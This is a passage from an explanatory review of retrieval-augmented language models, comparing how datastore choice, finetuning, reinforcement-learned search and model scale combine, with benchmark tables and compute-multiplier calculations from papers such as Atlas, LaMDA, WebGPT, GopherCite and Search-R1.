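Retrieval turned a right answer into a wrong one on one question in ten, usually because the search had fetched the wrong paragraph. The search had much room for improvement, since the paragraph it fetched contained the answer to only 42% of all questions, and to hardly any of those that GPT-3 got wrong both with and without retrieval.

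Most of the losses were on popular subjects, where GPT-3 could already answer correctly without searching. Mallen and colleagues therefore proposed searching only if the subject's popularity is below a threshold. They chose a separate threshold for each kind of fact, using questions set aside for the purpose. The best version, which also had GPT-3 write some background text, reached 46.5%, 5.3 points more than the best method that treated all questions alike. The rule also roughly halved the cost of using GPT-3, because prompts without search results are shorter and cheaper. It did little for small models, which could answer so few questions unaided that they needed to search almost every time.

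A rule that always chose correctly between GPT-3's two answers would have scored 51%, the sum of the first three rows. A rule based on page views comes fairly close to this score, but it works best for questions like those in PopQA, which have one clearly named subject.

### A trillion tokens to search

Atlas and PopQA relied mainly on Wikipedia and modest web collections. Shao, He and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of enlarging the datastore in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*. Their datastore, MassiveDS, has 1.4 trillion tokens, more than four fifths of them from general web pages and the rest from books, scientific papers, code and other specialist sources.

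Building a separate index for every datastore size would have taken far too many computing resources. Instead, they searched the whole datastore once for each question, kept a long list of results and deleted a random share of them. If they deleted nine tenths, for example, the top three remaining results would almost certainly match the top three from a datastore one tenth the size.

Scores on trivia and search questions kept rising as the datastore grew, with no clear sign of levelling off. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, with fewer than 100 billion tokens to search, beat the 13-billion-parameter version without retrieval on both kinds of question. The table compares the smaller model's percentage scores using the full datastore with its scores using only a copy of Wikipedia. MedQA consists of questions from medical exams.

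| Test | No retrieval | Wikipedia | MassiveDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.1 | 72.6 | 77.0 |
| Natural Questions | 26.6 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| MedQA | 36.6 | 38.5 | 39.4 |
| MMLU | 45.8 | 48.3 | 49.3 |

Most of the benefit came from Wikipedia, a tiny part of the collection. On Natural Questions, the other trillion tokens added nothing, partly because the test's answers come from a Wikipedia copy of the same year. The advantage of a broad datastore is that nobody has to know in advance which source a question will need. Shao and colleagues found that the search automatically favored scientific papers for medical questions and Wikipedia for general ones.

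A bigger datastore also contains more passages that look relevant but are not. When Shao and colleagues used the known answers to reorder the results, moving passages that contained them to the top, scores on both the trivia and the search questions rose well above those with a realistic reranker. The datastore often had the answer, but the search did not put it among the top three results.

### Questions that need reasoning

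The gains on MMLU and MedQA were small, in line with a common view that retrieval helps with facts but not reasoning. Lyu and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had searched the wrong text. Wikipedia rarely explains how to solve a mechanics problem. A fast search of MassiveDS needed over 12 terabytes of memory, more than most laboratories had.

CompactDS is smaller but better chosen. Lyu and colleagues used filters designed for pretraining data to cut their web text from 894 billion words to 172 billion, mostly by selecting for educational value. They added textbooks and other teaching material, maths pages, academic papers, code and discussion forums. They also removed passages that closely matched any test question, so that models couldn't retrieve the test material.

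They then tested two Llama 3 models with ten passages per question. MMLU Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, and AGI Eval draws on exams such as the SAT. MATH has competition problems, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions meant to be hard to answer even with a search engine. The scores are percentages.

| Test | 8 billion, alone | 8 billion, with CompactDS | 70 billion, alone | 70 billion, with CompactDS |
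|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, science and maths | 60.2 | 66.8 | 74.7 | 78.6 |
| MMLU Pro | 39.8 | 53.1 | 57.8 | 65.4 |
| AGI Eval | 56.2 | 58.9 | 71.1 | 72.2 |
| MATH | 46.9 | 55.9 | 72.3 | 77.0 |
| GPQA, physics | 26.7 | 29.4 | 64.2 | 62.0 |
| GPQA, biology | 47.4 | 47.4 | 78.2 | 73.1 |
| GPQA, chemistry | 25.7 | 29.0 | 50.8 | 45.4 |

The gain of 13 points on MMLU Pro is large for a method that only adds text to the prompt. Lyu and colleagues usually report gains in relative terms, so they describe this rise, from 39.8 to 53.1, as 33%. In the conference version, which has the same title (Lyu, Duan and colleagues, 2026), the relative gains are largest on MMLU Pro (34%) and GPQA (26%), and smaller on MATH (14%) and MMLU (11%).

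Retrieval helped the larger model less, raising its average over all the tests by 2.4 points, compared with 6.8 for the smaller one. Its scores fell on all three GPQA subjects, although GPQA has only 448 questions, so some of that decline may be chance. Retrieval can still help a strong reasoner. With it, QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, went from 58.1% to 63.1% on a selection of the hardest GPQA questions and from 91.0% to 93.2% on a sample of MATH.

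The choice of sources made a clear difference. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 47.4% on MMLU Pro with a datastore of only teaching material, and 52.7% on MATH with only maths pages. The copy of Wikipedia most often used for retrieval raised the average over all tests by less than one point. Earlier failures therefore had more to do with the use of Wikipedia as a source than with retrieval itself.

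With the 8-billion-parameter model, CompactDS also did better than Google Search, averaging 55.1% against 51.3%. This comparison somewhat favors CompactDS, because Lyu and colleagues filtered Google's results more strictly for text that overlapped with the test questions. Without the filter, Google's score on MMLU Pro rose from 42.8% to 46.4%, still well below CompactDS's 53.1%. With QwQ, the two sources were about equally good.

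Retrieval seems to help with questions that call for reasoning by supplying facts from which the model can draw a conclusion. Izacard and colleagues read the passages that Atlas retrieved for 50 MMLU questions it answered correctly. In 26% of cases, a passage stated everything needed, such as a definition or the exact figure. In another 44%, the passages gave background that would help a non-expert narrow down the options.

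Lyu and colleagues estimated how much better search could help by choosing, from 100 passages, the three that most raised the probability of the correct answer. With these passages, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 71.2% on MMLU, MMLU Pro and AGI Eval, slightly above the 70-billion-parameter model without retrieval. The estimate is probably too high, because a few of the 100 passages will push the model towards the right option by luck, and this method selects them.

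### Models with a separate memory for facts

In all these systems except RETRO, the reader has gone through ordinary pretraining, so it has already spent parameters on facts that it could look up. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, tried to avoid this by stopping the model from memorizing the facts in the first place. (They later changed "large" to "limited", which describes the idea better.)

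A language model first marks the specific facts in 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text. In a sentence about Napoleon's birth, for example, the date goes into a database under the entry "Napoleon, birth date". A new model then trains on the marked text, but the date does not count towards its loss, so the model is trained to write a lookup request at that point rather than to memorize the date. When the trained model writes a request, software finds the closest entry in the database and inserts its value into the text.

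Zhao and colleagues tested this with short biographies, counting the share of claims that a reference source supported. Their model, with 382 million parameters, scored 31.9%. The same model with ordinary training scored 14.0%, and Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters scored 34.0%. When they switched the database off, their model's score fell to 12.8%, which suggests that most of the facts were stored outside the network. Even with the database on, about two thirds of the model's claims were unsupported. The test also suited the method, since a Wikipedia database covers biographical facts unusually well.

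A database of this form can hold a birth date but not an explanation, and it depends on the model wording its request in roughly the right way. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes both restrictions. Its memory holds short pieces of free text, each linked to the document it came from. When the model needs a fact, it uses its internal state as the search vector instead of writing out a request. During training, a second objective pulls this vector towards the vector of a question with the same answer, such as "When was Napoleon born?", and away from the vectors of other questions.

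The best Co-LMLM model, which has 360 million parameters and a memory of about 240 million entries from Wikipedia, scored 21.7% on a revised version of SimpleQA. It scored 0.5% without its memory, and the same model with ordinary training scored 1.3%. On PopQA, Co-LMLM scored 50.6% and the ordinarily trained model scored 18.9%. The two models had about the same general language skills.

Feldman and colleagues point out that 21.7% is similar to the score of GPT-4o mini and higher than that of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those models are older and had to answer from memory, so the comparison mainly shows how much a store of facts helps on a test of obscure facts. The model also didn't consult its store as often as it should have. Forcing it to look something up before answering raised some scores by up to 9.3 points.

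*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduced DeepSeek's Engram, which also has a lookup memory, but of a very different kind. Engram takes the last few tokens, such as "Princess of Wales", and uses a fixed formula to convert them into positions in a huge table. Each position holds a vector of numbers that the model learned in training along with its other parameters. A gate compares the vector with the current context and reduces its influence if the two do not fit. The network then adds the result to its calculations.

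Engram is based on the idea that ordinary networks waste several layers on recognizing familiar phrases, which a table could do in one step. Cheng and colleagues compared a 27-billion-parameter Engram model with a mixture-of-experts model that matched it in parameters and computation. The Engram model scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU, and its lead was larger on some reasoning tests, such as BBH (5.0 points). In smaller experiments, models did best when the table held 20–25% of the parameters that are idle at any given moment.

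| Design | What the memory holds | What triggers a match | Can a person edit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document search | Passages of text | Similar meaning | Yes |
| Zhao and colleagues | Single facts in a database | A written request | Yes |
| Feldman and colleagues | Short pieces of text | The model's internal state | Yes |
| Engram | Learned vectors | The exact last few tokens | No |

Engram makes a model larger with little slowdown, so it belongs as much to the case for scale as to the case for retrieval. The tokens alone determine which vectors the model looks up in its table, so software can fetch the vectors in advance from ordinary computer memory, which is much cheaper than the memory on AI chips. A table with 100 billion parameters slowed the model by less than 3%. But adding a new fact still requires more training, and nobody can look in the table to see where an answer came from.

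### Updating facts and checking sources

Borgeaud and colleagues argued that updating a datastore would take orders of magnitude less compute than retraining a model, but they did not test whether the model's answers would change to match. Izacard and colleagues tested this by collecting questions whose answers had changed between 2017 and 2020, such as which club the footballer Theo Walcott played for, and finetuning Atlas on a few hundred of them with the 2017 answers. When Atlas searched a 2017 copy of Wikipedia, it gave the 2017 answer to 57.7% of the test questions. After they replaced this with a 2020 copy, without further training, Atlas gave the 2020 answer to 53.1%.

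Updating therefore worked nearly as well as starting with the right text. Atlas still gave the old answer to 10.2% of the questions after the swap. Those answers may have come from its training or from the newer articles, since a footballer's page also lists his former clubs. A similar model without retrieval got only 3.6% of the 2020 answers right even after finetuning on 2020 examples, probably because its pretraining text was older.

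A newer datastore can lower scores. On Natural Questions, Atlas did best with Wikipedia from December 2018 (45.1%) and worse with the copy from December 2021 (41.3%), because answers are graded against those that were correct around 2018. For example, one question is when Ireland last beat England at Twickenham, and Ireland has won there since.

Deleting facts is harder with ordinary document search, because the model that reads the documents may also have the facts in its parameters. Models that never memorized the facts do not have this problem. Zhao and colleagues tested their method on facts about 200 invented authors and removed some of the authors' entries from the database. A statistical test could not distinguish the resulting model from one that had never seen those entries, and its other abilities did not get worse. The best rival method, which retrains the model's parameters to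 forget the facts, made the model worse at other things.

The evidence is more mixed for the other claimed advantage, that people can check the sources. Retrieval does make some checks possible. Izacard and colleagues searched Atlas's passages for leaked test questions, estimated that 2.8% of MMLU questions had leaked, and reran the test without the suspicious passages. The score fell only from 56.4% to 55.8%. Removing the same material from a model's parameters would have required retraining the model.

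A system can retrieve a passage without basing its answer on it. Of the 50 correct answers that Izacard and colleagues examined, 28% came with passages that contained nothing obviously useful, so Atlas had probably relied on its parameters or guessed. A user who saw those passages listed as sources would have been wrong to treat them as support. Co-LMLM links its answers to sources more closely, because it copies each retrieved fact directly into the answer and can identify the document it came from. This also makes errors easier to trace. Feldman and colleagues found that most of the model's errors on PopQA came from retrieving the wrong entry, fewer from not searching at all, and very few from misusing a correct entry.

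## The case for combining all three

The case for combining retrieval, finetuning and scale is that each makes up for a weakness in the others. Retrieval supplies facts, but a good datastore doesn't help a model that fails to search it, as Co-LMLM sometimes did, or that relies on the wrong passage, as GPT-3 sometimes did on PopQA. Finetuning teaches the model when to search, what to search for, and how to use and cite what it finds. Scale gives it the reading ability and background knowledge to judge whether a passage is relevant and believable.

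If this is right, the methods should be worth more together than separately. Suppose a model answers 20% of questions correctly on its own, 30% with search and 35% after finetuning. If the gains simply add up, it should reach 45% with both. If it reaches 55%, each method has made the other more useful, and they are complements. If it reaches only 37%, they are substitutes, because they mostly correct the same errors. The difference from simple addition is

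surplus = both − search only − finetuning only + neither,

which is 10 points in the first case and −8 in the second. A developer who faces substitutes should buy whichever is cheapest, but complements are worth buying together.

### LaMDA

Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) came close to testing this in *LaMDA*, a paper on a Google chatbot. They pretrained models with 2, 8 and 137 billion parameters, then finetuned each in two stages.

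In the first stage, crowdworkers rated the responses in 6,400 conversations for quality and in 8,000 for safety. The model learned to predict these ratings and used its predictions to choose among its own candidate responses.

The second stage taught the model to search. In 4,000 conversations with about 40,000 turns, crowdworkers looked up any claim that needed checking, recorded their search queries and rewrote the response to fit what they found. They also marked queries and rewrites as correct or incorrect in another 1,000 conversations. The annotations amounted to less than 0.001% of the pretraining data. Finetuning the largest model took 36 hours on 64 chips, compared with 58 days on 1,024 chips for pretraining.

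The finetuned model answers in a loop:

1. It drafts a response.
2. It reads the draft and writes a query to a set of tools, which consists of a search system, a calculator and a translator.
3. It reads the result, then either writes another query or sends the user a corrected response. The first word it writes determines which.

In one example, a user asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne. The draft claimed that she had inspired Miró, who was active until the late 1960s, although her first solo exhibitions were in the early 1970s. Two searches found nothing to support the claim. The final response dropped it and instead mentioned, with a link to the source, that she had practised Japanese flower arrangement.

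Thoppilan and colleagues measured groundedness. Among responses that make claims about the outside world, this is the share whose claims an authoritative source supports.

| Parameters | Pretrained only | Finetuned, with search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 45.0% | 53.0% | 8.0 points |
| 8 billion | 47.1% | 64.6% | 17.5 points |
| 137 billion | 57.9% | 73.2% | 15.3 points |

Scaling alone added only 13 points, even with nearly 70 times as many parameters, and left the model far behind crowdworkers who could use the search tools. An 8-billion-parameter model with finetuning and search did better than the largest model without them, but even the largest finetuned model remained well behind people.

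The strongest version scored 28.2 points higher than the weakest. Scale alone added 12.9 points, and finetuning with search added 8.0 to the smallest model, so combining them added 7.3 points more than the sum of their separate gains. All of this extra gain appeared between 2 and 8 billion parameters. Beyond that, the gain from finetuning and search shrank slightly. The smallest model may have been too weak to write useful queries or use the results, but Thoppilan and colleagues did not test this. The largest model was also pretrained for about six times as many steps as the others, so its advantage comes from more text as well as more parameters.

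Groundedness scores also don't reflect that the finetuned models made factual claims more often. Thoppilan and colleagues report the share of all responses that contained supported claims, which can be combined with groundedness to calculate the share that contained unsupported ones. The unsupported share fell from 30% to 23% for the largest model and from 33% to 28% for the middle one, but rose from 36% to 37% for the smallest. Finetuning and search made the smallest model more informative but no more truthful. This is better evidence than the groundedness scores that finetuning and search need a certain amount of scale.

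The experiment provides less evidence about search. For the largest model, finetuning for quality and safety raised groundedness from 57.9% to 67.9% before the model could search, and learning to search added only another 5.3 points. Thoppilan and colleagues do not report these steps for the smaller models, and they did not test search without finetuning. The LaMDA results therefore show how scale combines with finetuning and search together, but not how finetuning and search combine with each other.

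The finished model still made odd mistakes. It correctly told a user that Yuri Gagarin never landed on the moon, and shortly afterwards said that he had brought back moon rocks.

### WebGPT

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser. The model reads a summary of the current page and writes one command at a time. It can search Bing, follow a link, find a phrase on the page, quote a passage, scroll, go back, or stop and answer. Each step starts from a fresh summary, so the model retains only what the summary records. After at most 100 commands, it writes an answer from the question and the passages it has quoted.

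GPT-3 could not use these commands without further training. Contractors recorded about 6,200 demonstrations, which took 15 minutes each on average, and compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, at 10 minutes each, for a total of roughly 5,000 hours of work. Nearly all the questions came from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The contractors judged whether a reliable source or common knowledge supported an answer's claims, and did not have to find out for themselves whether the answer was true.

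Nakano and colleagues first finetuned GPT-3 to imitate the demonstrations, then trained a reward model on the comparisons. To answer a question, the system makes several complete attempts, each with its own browsing, and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, a method called best-of-*n* sampling. People preferred the largest model's best answer out of 64 to a single answer 68% of the time, to the contractors' own answers 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

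On TruthfulQA, the 175-billion-parameter WebGPT gave true answers to 75% of the questions and answers that were both true and informative to 54%. The second share rose with size across the three versions (760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters), whereas GPT-3's did not rise with either the default or the helpful prompt. Even the smallest WebGPT beat the largest GPT-3 on both measures. It did not do so by keeping quiet, since WebGPT nearly always tried to answer, while the largest GPT-3 with the helpful prompt replied "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions. (People graded WebGPT and an automatic grader scored GPT-3, so the size of the gap is approximate.)

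This appears to match the 2021 prediction by Lin, Hilton and Evans that scale would begin to help once combined with other methods, but the larger versions of WebGPT also had more attempts at each question. The smallest version generated 4 answers per question, the middle one 16 and the largest 64, and a reward model picked the best. Evans and colleagues point out that the largest version therefore used about 3,700 times as much computation per question as the smallest. For GPT-3, the ratio was about 230. The remaining factor of 16 comes from the increase from 4 attempts to 64. The larger versions also used larger reward models.

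The scaling experiments in *WebGPT* give a rough idea of how much the extra attempts could matter. Nakano and colleagues scored answers on a scale where a lead of one point means that people prefer the better answer 73% of the time. Doubling the number of parameters added about 0.09 points. Going from 760 million to 175 billion takes nearly eight doublings, which would add about 0.7 points. A 68% preference for the best of 64 answers over a single one corresponds to

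ln(0.68 / 0.32) ≈ 0.75 points.

By this estimate, making 64 attempts instead of one improved answers as much as making the model 230 times larger. The TruthfulQA comparison involves a smaller increase, from 4 attempts to 64, and preferences on ELI5 don't directly measure truthfulness. Still, the extra attempts could explain much of the rise.

In the same experiments, doubling the number of demonstrations added about 0.13 points, a larger gain than from doubling the model's size. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8%, compared with about 0.4% for doubling its parameters. The trends for parameters were noisy, but another 1,500 hours of demonstrations would probably have helped more than a model twice as large.

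A separate test better isolates the effect of browsing. Nakano and colleagues finetuned the largest GPT-3 on 256 trivia questions twice, once with WebGPT's answer to each question in the input and once without. With WebGPT's answers, it answered 69.5% of test questions correctly, compared with 58.7% without them. On questions that didn't overlap with the trivia training set, the scores were 52.4% and 39.0%.

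There is also a little evidence that scale improves judgment. Nakano and colleagues wrote 60 questions about conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. All three versions of WebGPT contradicted the false belief more often than they endorsed it, and the larger versions did so more consistently, though they again had more attempts, which may explain the difference. When asked about dreams and wishes, even the largest version answered that a wish can come true "by the power of thought".

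### Learning to quote and to decline

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a version of DeepMind's Gopher finetuned to back each answer with a quotation. The system sends the user's question to Google, and the model writes an answer followed by a passage from one of the results. Software can restrict the model's choice of words so that the passage matches the source exactly. A reward model trained on 33,000 human comparisons then picks the best of up to 64 candidates.

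Raters found GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported by the accompanying quotation on 80% of 115 search questions and 67% of 121 ELI5 questions. The reward model's score also works as a measure of confidence. When the system replied "I don't know" to the 30% of questions with the lowest scores, the figures for the remaining questions rose to about 90% and 80%.

GopherCite's comparison of model sizes avoids the main problem with WebGPT's. Menick and colleagues tested versions with 1.4, 7 and 280 billion parameters, using the same reward model and up to 64 attempts for each. The largest was clearly the best, so scale helps a model that has learned to use search results, even when larger models get no extra attempts. They did not run the same comparison without search, so we can't calculate a surplus.

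On TruthfulQA, however, the combination barely raised the share of answers that were both true and informative, from 21.2% for Gopher without search or finetuning to 22.2% for GopherCite. The share of true answers fell from 31.0% to 22.4% because GopherCite attempted more questions. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. A true answer would have been hard to support, since people rarely write online that Red Bull doesn't make you grow wings.

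GopherCite combined a large model, human feedback and Google search, so combining all three is not enough to make a model truthful. Its finetuning rewarded answers supported by a quotation, and Menick and colleagues did not try to exclude unreliable sources. WebGPT's contractors also rated how trustworthy the sources were, which may partly explain why WebGPT did so much better on the same test.

### Learning to search by trial and error

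Because demonstrations of people searching are expensive, later researchers have replaced them with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different searches and is rewarded for reaching the right answer. *Reasoning RAG via System 1 or System 2* (2025), a survey of such systems, argues that models only instructed to search can be inconsistent on complex tasks, and that training makes them more reliable. *ReSearch* (2025) describes a system that learned to combine reasoning and search without examples of how to reason.

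*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the most useful results for our question. The model reasons in writing and can search by putting a query between two special markers. Software then searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, inserts three passages into the text, and lets the model continue. The model has at most four turns to search or answer. The reward is 1 if its final answer matches the reference answer exactly, and 0 otherwise.

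This reward includes no bonus for searching, but the model searched more as training went on because searching led to more correct answers. It was important to train the model only on the words it wrote itself. When training also covered the retrieved passages, the average score of a 7-billion-parameter version fell from 43.1% to 34.3%.

One question was where the singer behind the perfume Curious was born. A model that had learned to reason without search misidentified the singer as Beyoncé and answered Houston. Search-R1 looked up the perfume, found that it was Britney Spears's, looked up her birthplace and answered McComb, Mississippi. Its second query depended on the result of the first, so a single search for the original question might not have been enough.

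Jin and colleagues tested three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with neither search nor reinforcement learning, with each alone, and with both, so we can calculate the surplus. The table averages their results over three tests of mostly single facts (Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA) and four tests that require combining several facts. "Search only" means one search with the original question, and "training only" means reinforcement learning to answer from memory. Scores are percentages.

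| Parameters | Questions | Neither | Search only | Training only | Both | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Single facts | 16.7 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 42.1 | −11.4 |
| 7 billion | Single facts | 22.7 | 44.2 | 33.5 | 46.7 | −8.3 |
| 14 billion | Single facts | 30.4 | 42.9 | 40.5 | 50.9 | −2.1 |
| 3 billion | Several facts | 10.9 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 25.3 | +2.6 |
| 7 billion | Several facts | 14.6 | 20.0 | 22.4 | 32.5 | +4.7 |
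| 14 billion | Several facts | 16.9 | 17.1 | 29.0 | 37.6 | +8.5 |

Search and training are substitutes when a question asks for a single fact. On PopQA, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 39.2% with search only and 39.7% with both, because one search usually determines whether the model finds the answer. Search and training complement each other at every model size when a question combines several facts. Training teaches the model to break up the question and use one result to plan the next search, but these skills are of little use without anything to search.

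The surplus also grows with size in both groups, as the case for combining all three predicts. This is partly because larger untrained models benefited less from search. Across all seven tests, search alone added 13.6 points at 3 billion parameters but only 5.4 at 14 billion. Lyu and colleagues saw a similar decline between their 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models. With reinforcement learning, search added 10.1 points at the smallest size and 9.4 at the largest. Finetuning may therefore keep retrieval useful to larger models.

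The trend with size depends on which model counts as "search only", though. The trained model can search repeatedly, while the "search only" model searches once. Jin and colleagues also tested Search-o1, which prompts an untrained model to search as it reasons. If we use Search-o1 as "search only", the surplus on questions that combine several facts is −2.5 points at 3 billion parameters, 6.8 at 7 billion and 1.9 at 14 billion. It is still positive for the two larger models but no longer rises steadily. Training choices can also change the scores by more than these surpluses. Switching to another reinforcement learning algorithm lowered one 7-billion-parameter version's average from 43.1% to 35.0%.

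### Leading models with search

All these models are small by current standards. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 leading models from late 2025. One test has 2,104 questions that models must answer from memory. Another gives every model the same search tool and has 1,884 questions, many of which require several searches.

| Model | Correct from memory | Correct with search |
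|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 15.8% | 67.3% |

The two tests use different questions, so subtracting one column from the other does not give the effect of search. The gaps between models are more informative. The best and worst scores among the 15 models are 61 points apart when the models answer from memory and 24 points apart when they can search. GPT-5 mini is 40 points behind GPT-5 on the memory test and 10 points behind on the search test.

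This suggests that search can supply much of the knowledge that a smaller model lacks, which would make scale and retrieval substitutes. The search test probably exaggerates this effect, because Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues excluded every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer from memory, which removed some of the advantage of knowing more.

GPT-5 mini also declined fewer questions with search (23%, against 68% in the memory test), and it was much more accurate on the questions it attempted (88%, against 50%). More searching did not always bring a higher score. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest with an average of 3.4 searches per question, while Grok 4 Fast averaged 4.7.

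Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues compare scores with and without search on the same questions only once. On questions that each link two facts, the Gemini models available when the researchers wrote the test scored 30% without search and 38% with it, a small gain for questions meant to require searching. The paper does not give a matching pair of scores for Gemini 3 Pro, so it does not show whether newer models benefit more from the same tool.

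### How to test for complementarity

A proper test would need eight versions of a model, covering every combination of small or large, finetuned or not, and with or without search. They should all answer the same questions with the same number of attempts. The finetuned versions without search should get a similar amount of finetuning for answering from memory, as in Jin and colleagues' experiment, and the versions with search but no finetuning should be free to search more than once. We could then calculate the surplus from finetuning and search for each model size. If all three methods complement one another, the large model's surplus should be bigger.

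Percentages make this harder to interpret, because no model can score above 100%. Suppose that search alone gets 60% of questions right and finetuning alone gets 50%, starting from a model that gets none right. The two gains can't add up to 110%. If each method fixes errors independently of the other, we should expect

1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 80%,

so a shortfall from simple addition does not prove that the methods get in each other's way. On single facts, the 14-billion-parameter Search-R1 model fell 2.1 points short of simple addition, but came within half a point of the score we would expect from independent methods. The surplus on questions that combine several facts remains at all three sizes when we calculate it this way, which makes it more convincing.

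The test should also count wrong answers and abstentions separately. Search-R1 gives both a reward of zero, which encourages guessing. A surplus of correct answers on these tests shows that the methods complement each other for factual accuracy, but the same training could also have made the model less likely to answer "I don't know" when its searches find nothing.

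## How much scale each method is worth

Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing retrieval, finetuning and scaling, because five more points may be easy to gain on one test and very hard on another. Researchers therefore often convert gains into training compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call the result the compute-equivalent gain. It is also known as a compute multiplier, and we can calculate it in four steps:

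1. Train a plain model with an amount of compute C and measure its score.
2. Add the method to the same model and measure the new score.
3. Use the scores of other plain models to estimate C′, the compute at which a plain model would reach the new score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose a model trained with 10^23 operations scores 60%, and search raises its score to 65%. If a model without search would need 3 × 10^23 operations to score 65%, search has a multiplier of 3.

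Measuring a method's worth in compute has an advantage over measuring it in points. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance doesn't change when scores are converted to another scale that ranks every system in the same order. Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, shows that two resources can look like complements on one such scale and substitutes on another.

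Its weakness is the third step. If plain models hardly improve with compute, even a tiny gain corresponds to a very large C′. The multiplier then mainly reflects how little scaling helps on that test.

### Searching the training text

Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, measured how much extra compute retrieval is worth. They pretrained five models on filtered web pages, Wikipedia, scientific papers and maths text, using about 20 tokens per parameter. They then let the models search the same text, so any improvement suggests that pretraining had not extracted everything useful from it.

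They fitted a curve to the plain models' scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU:

accuracy = 25 + 69.07 / (1 + e^(−0.7968 × (log₁₀ C − 22.394))).

It starts at 25%, the score from random guessing, and levels off at 94.07%, which they take as the highest achievable score.

| Parameters | Training compute (operations) | Plain model | With retrieval | Compute for a plain model to match | Multiplier |
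|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 billion | 5.64 × 10^21 | 48.7% | 60.6% | 2.98 × 10^22 | 5.28 |
| 12.6 billion | 1.90 × 10^22 | 60.2% | 69.4% | 1.36 × 10^23 | 7.17 |
| 23.3 billion | 7.04 × 10^22 | 66.2% | 74.1% | 3.34 × 10^23 | 4.74 |
| 36.8 billion | 1.74 × 10^23 | 71.1% | 77.8% | 7.35 × 10^23 | 4.23 |
| 77.8 billion | 7.34 × 10^23 | 76.3% | 81.9% | 2.11 × 10^24 | 2.88 |

To get the last row, we solve the equation for C. The score with retrieval, 81.86%, is 56.86 points above guessing, or 0.8232 of the 69.07 points available. So

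log₁₀ C = 22.394 + ln(0.8232 / 0.1768) / 0.7968 ≈ 24.325,

which is about 2.11 × 10^24 operations. Dividing by the 7.34 × 10^23 that the model actually took gives 2.88.

The average multiplier is 4.86, and Fang and colleagues conclude that retrieval brings diminishing returns as models grow. The decline is probably less steep than the table suggests. The largest plain model scored 76.3%, but the curve predicts 77.7% for its compute. If we also use the curve to convert each plain model's score into compute, so that a chance low score affects both sides of the comparison, the five multipliers become 7.8, 4.9, 4.3, 4.0 and 4.0. The curve may also be too optimistic for large models, in which case a plain model would need more than 2.11 × 10^24 operations to score 81.9%, and the largest model's true multiplier would again be above 2.88.

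Two checks support the result. When Fang and colleagues restricted the search to a random sample about as large as the text each model had seen, the MMLU scores hardly changed, so the gain did not come from extra text. They also found 14.1% of the MMLU questions in the datasets, but removing the documents that overlapped with the questions made little difference.

Retrieval could still help because the model does extra computation when it reads the passages. Emadi lists this as one of three possible sources of a gain, along with new information and better access to information the model has already met. The subject scores suggest that access to facts doesn't explain the whole gain. The average multiplier was 6.2 for science and maths but only 2.5 for the humanities, although we might expect a search engine to help most with names and dates. Fang and colleagues suggest that scientific knowledge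 may be harder to absorb in pretraining, and that a longer input may let the model do more processing on the question.

They also used the same curve to estimate the value of extra computation alone. Having the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 answer each question several times and taking the most common answer was worth 2.10 times the training compute. Retrieval was worth 3.56 times, and both together 8.14 times. If the two had worked independently, we would expect 2.10 × 3.56 ≈ 7.5. Davidson and colleagues had suspected that combined methods would be worth much less than the product of their multipliers, but this combination was worth slightly more.

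### Why short factual questions gain so much more

Retrieval raised one Llama model's score from 71.6% to 77.7% on MMLU, and from 1.5% to 74.0% on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions.

Part of the difference comes from how much room each benchmark left for improvement. Llama could already recall or work out most MMLU answers, and random guessing gets a quarter of them right. SimpleQA has no options to choose from, and its questions are about specific facts that an 8-billion-parameter model has mostly not stored.

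The tests also differ in how much of the answer a passage can supply. More than 70% of SimpleQA's answers are on Wikipedia, so once the search finds the right page, the reader only has to copy a name or a date. For a physics question on MMLU, a passage may explain the relevant law, but the reader still has to apply it.

If this explanation is right, the SimpleQA score should depend heavily on whether the datastore contains the exact fact, and it does. With a common copy of Wikipedia from 2023, the system scored 55.4%. With a newer copy that Fang and colleagues extracted themselves, it scored 69.0%. Standard copies often drop the tables, bullet points and information boxes where many of the facts are. When they added the non-Wikipedia pages that SimpleQA's own makers list as sources, the score rose to 85.2%. (No real user could do this, but it gives an idea of how much better crawling of the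 web might achieve.)

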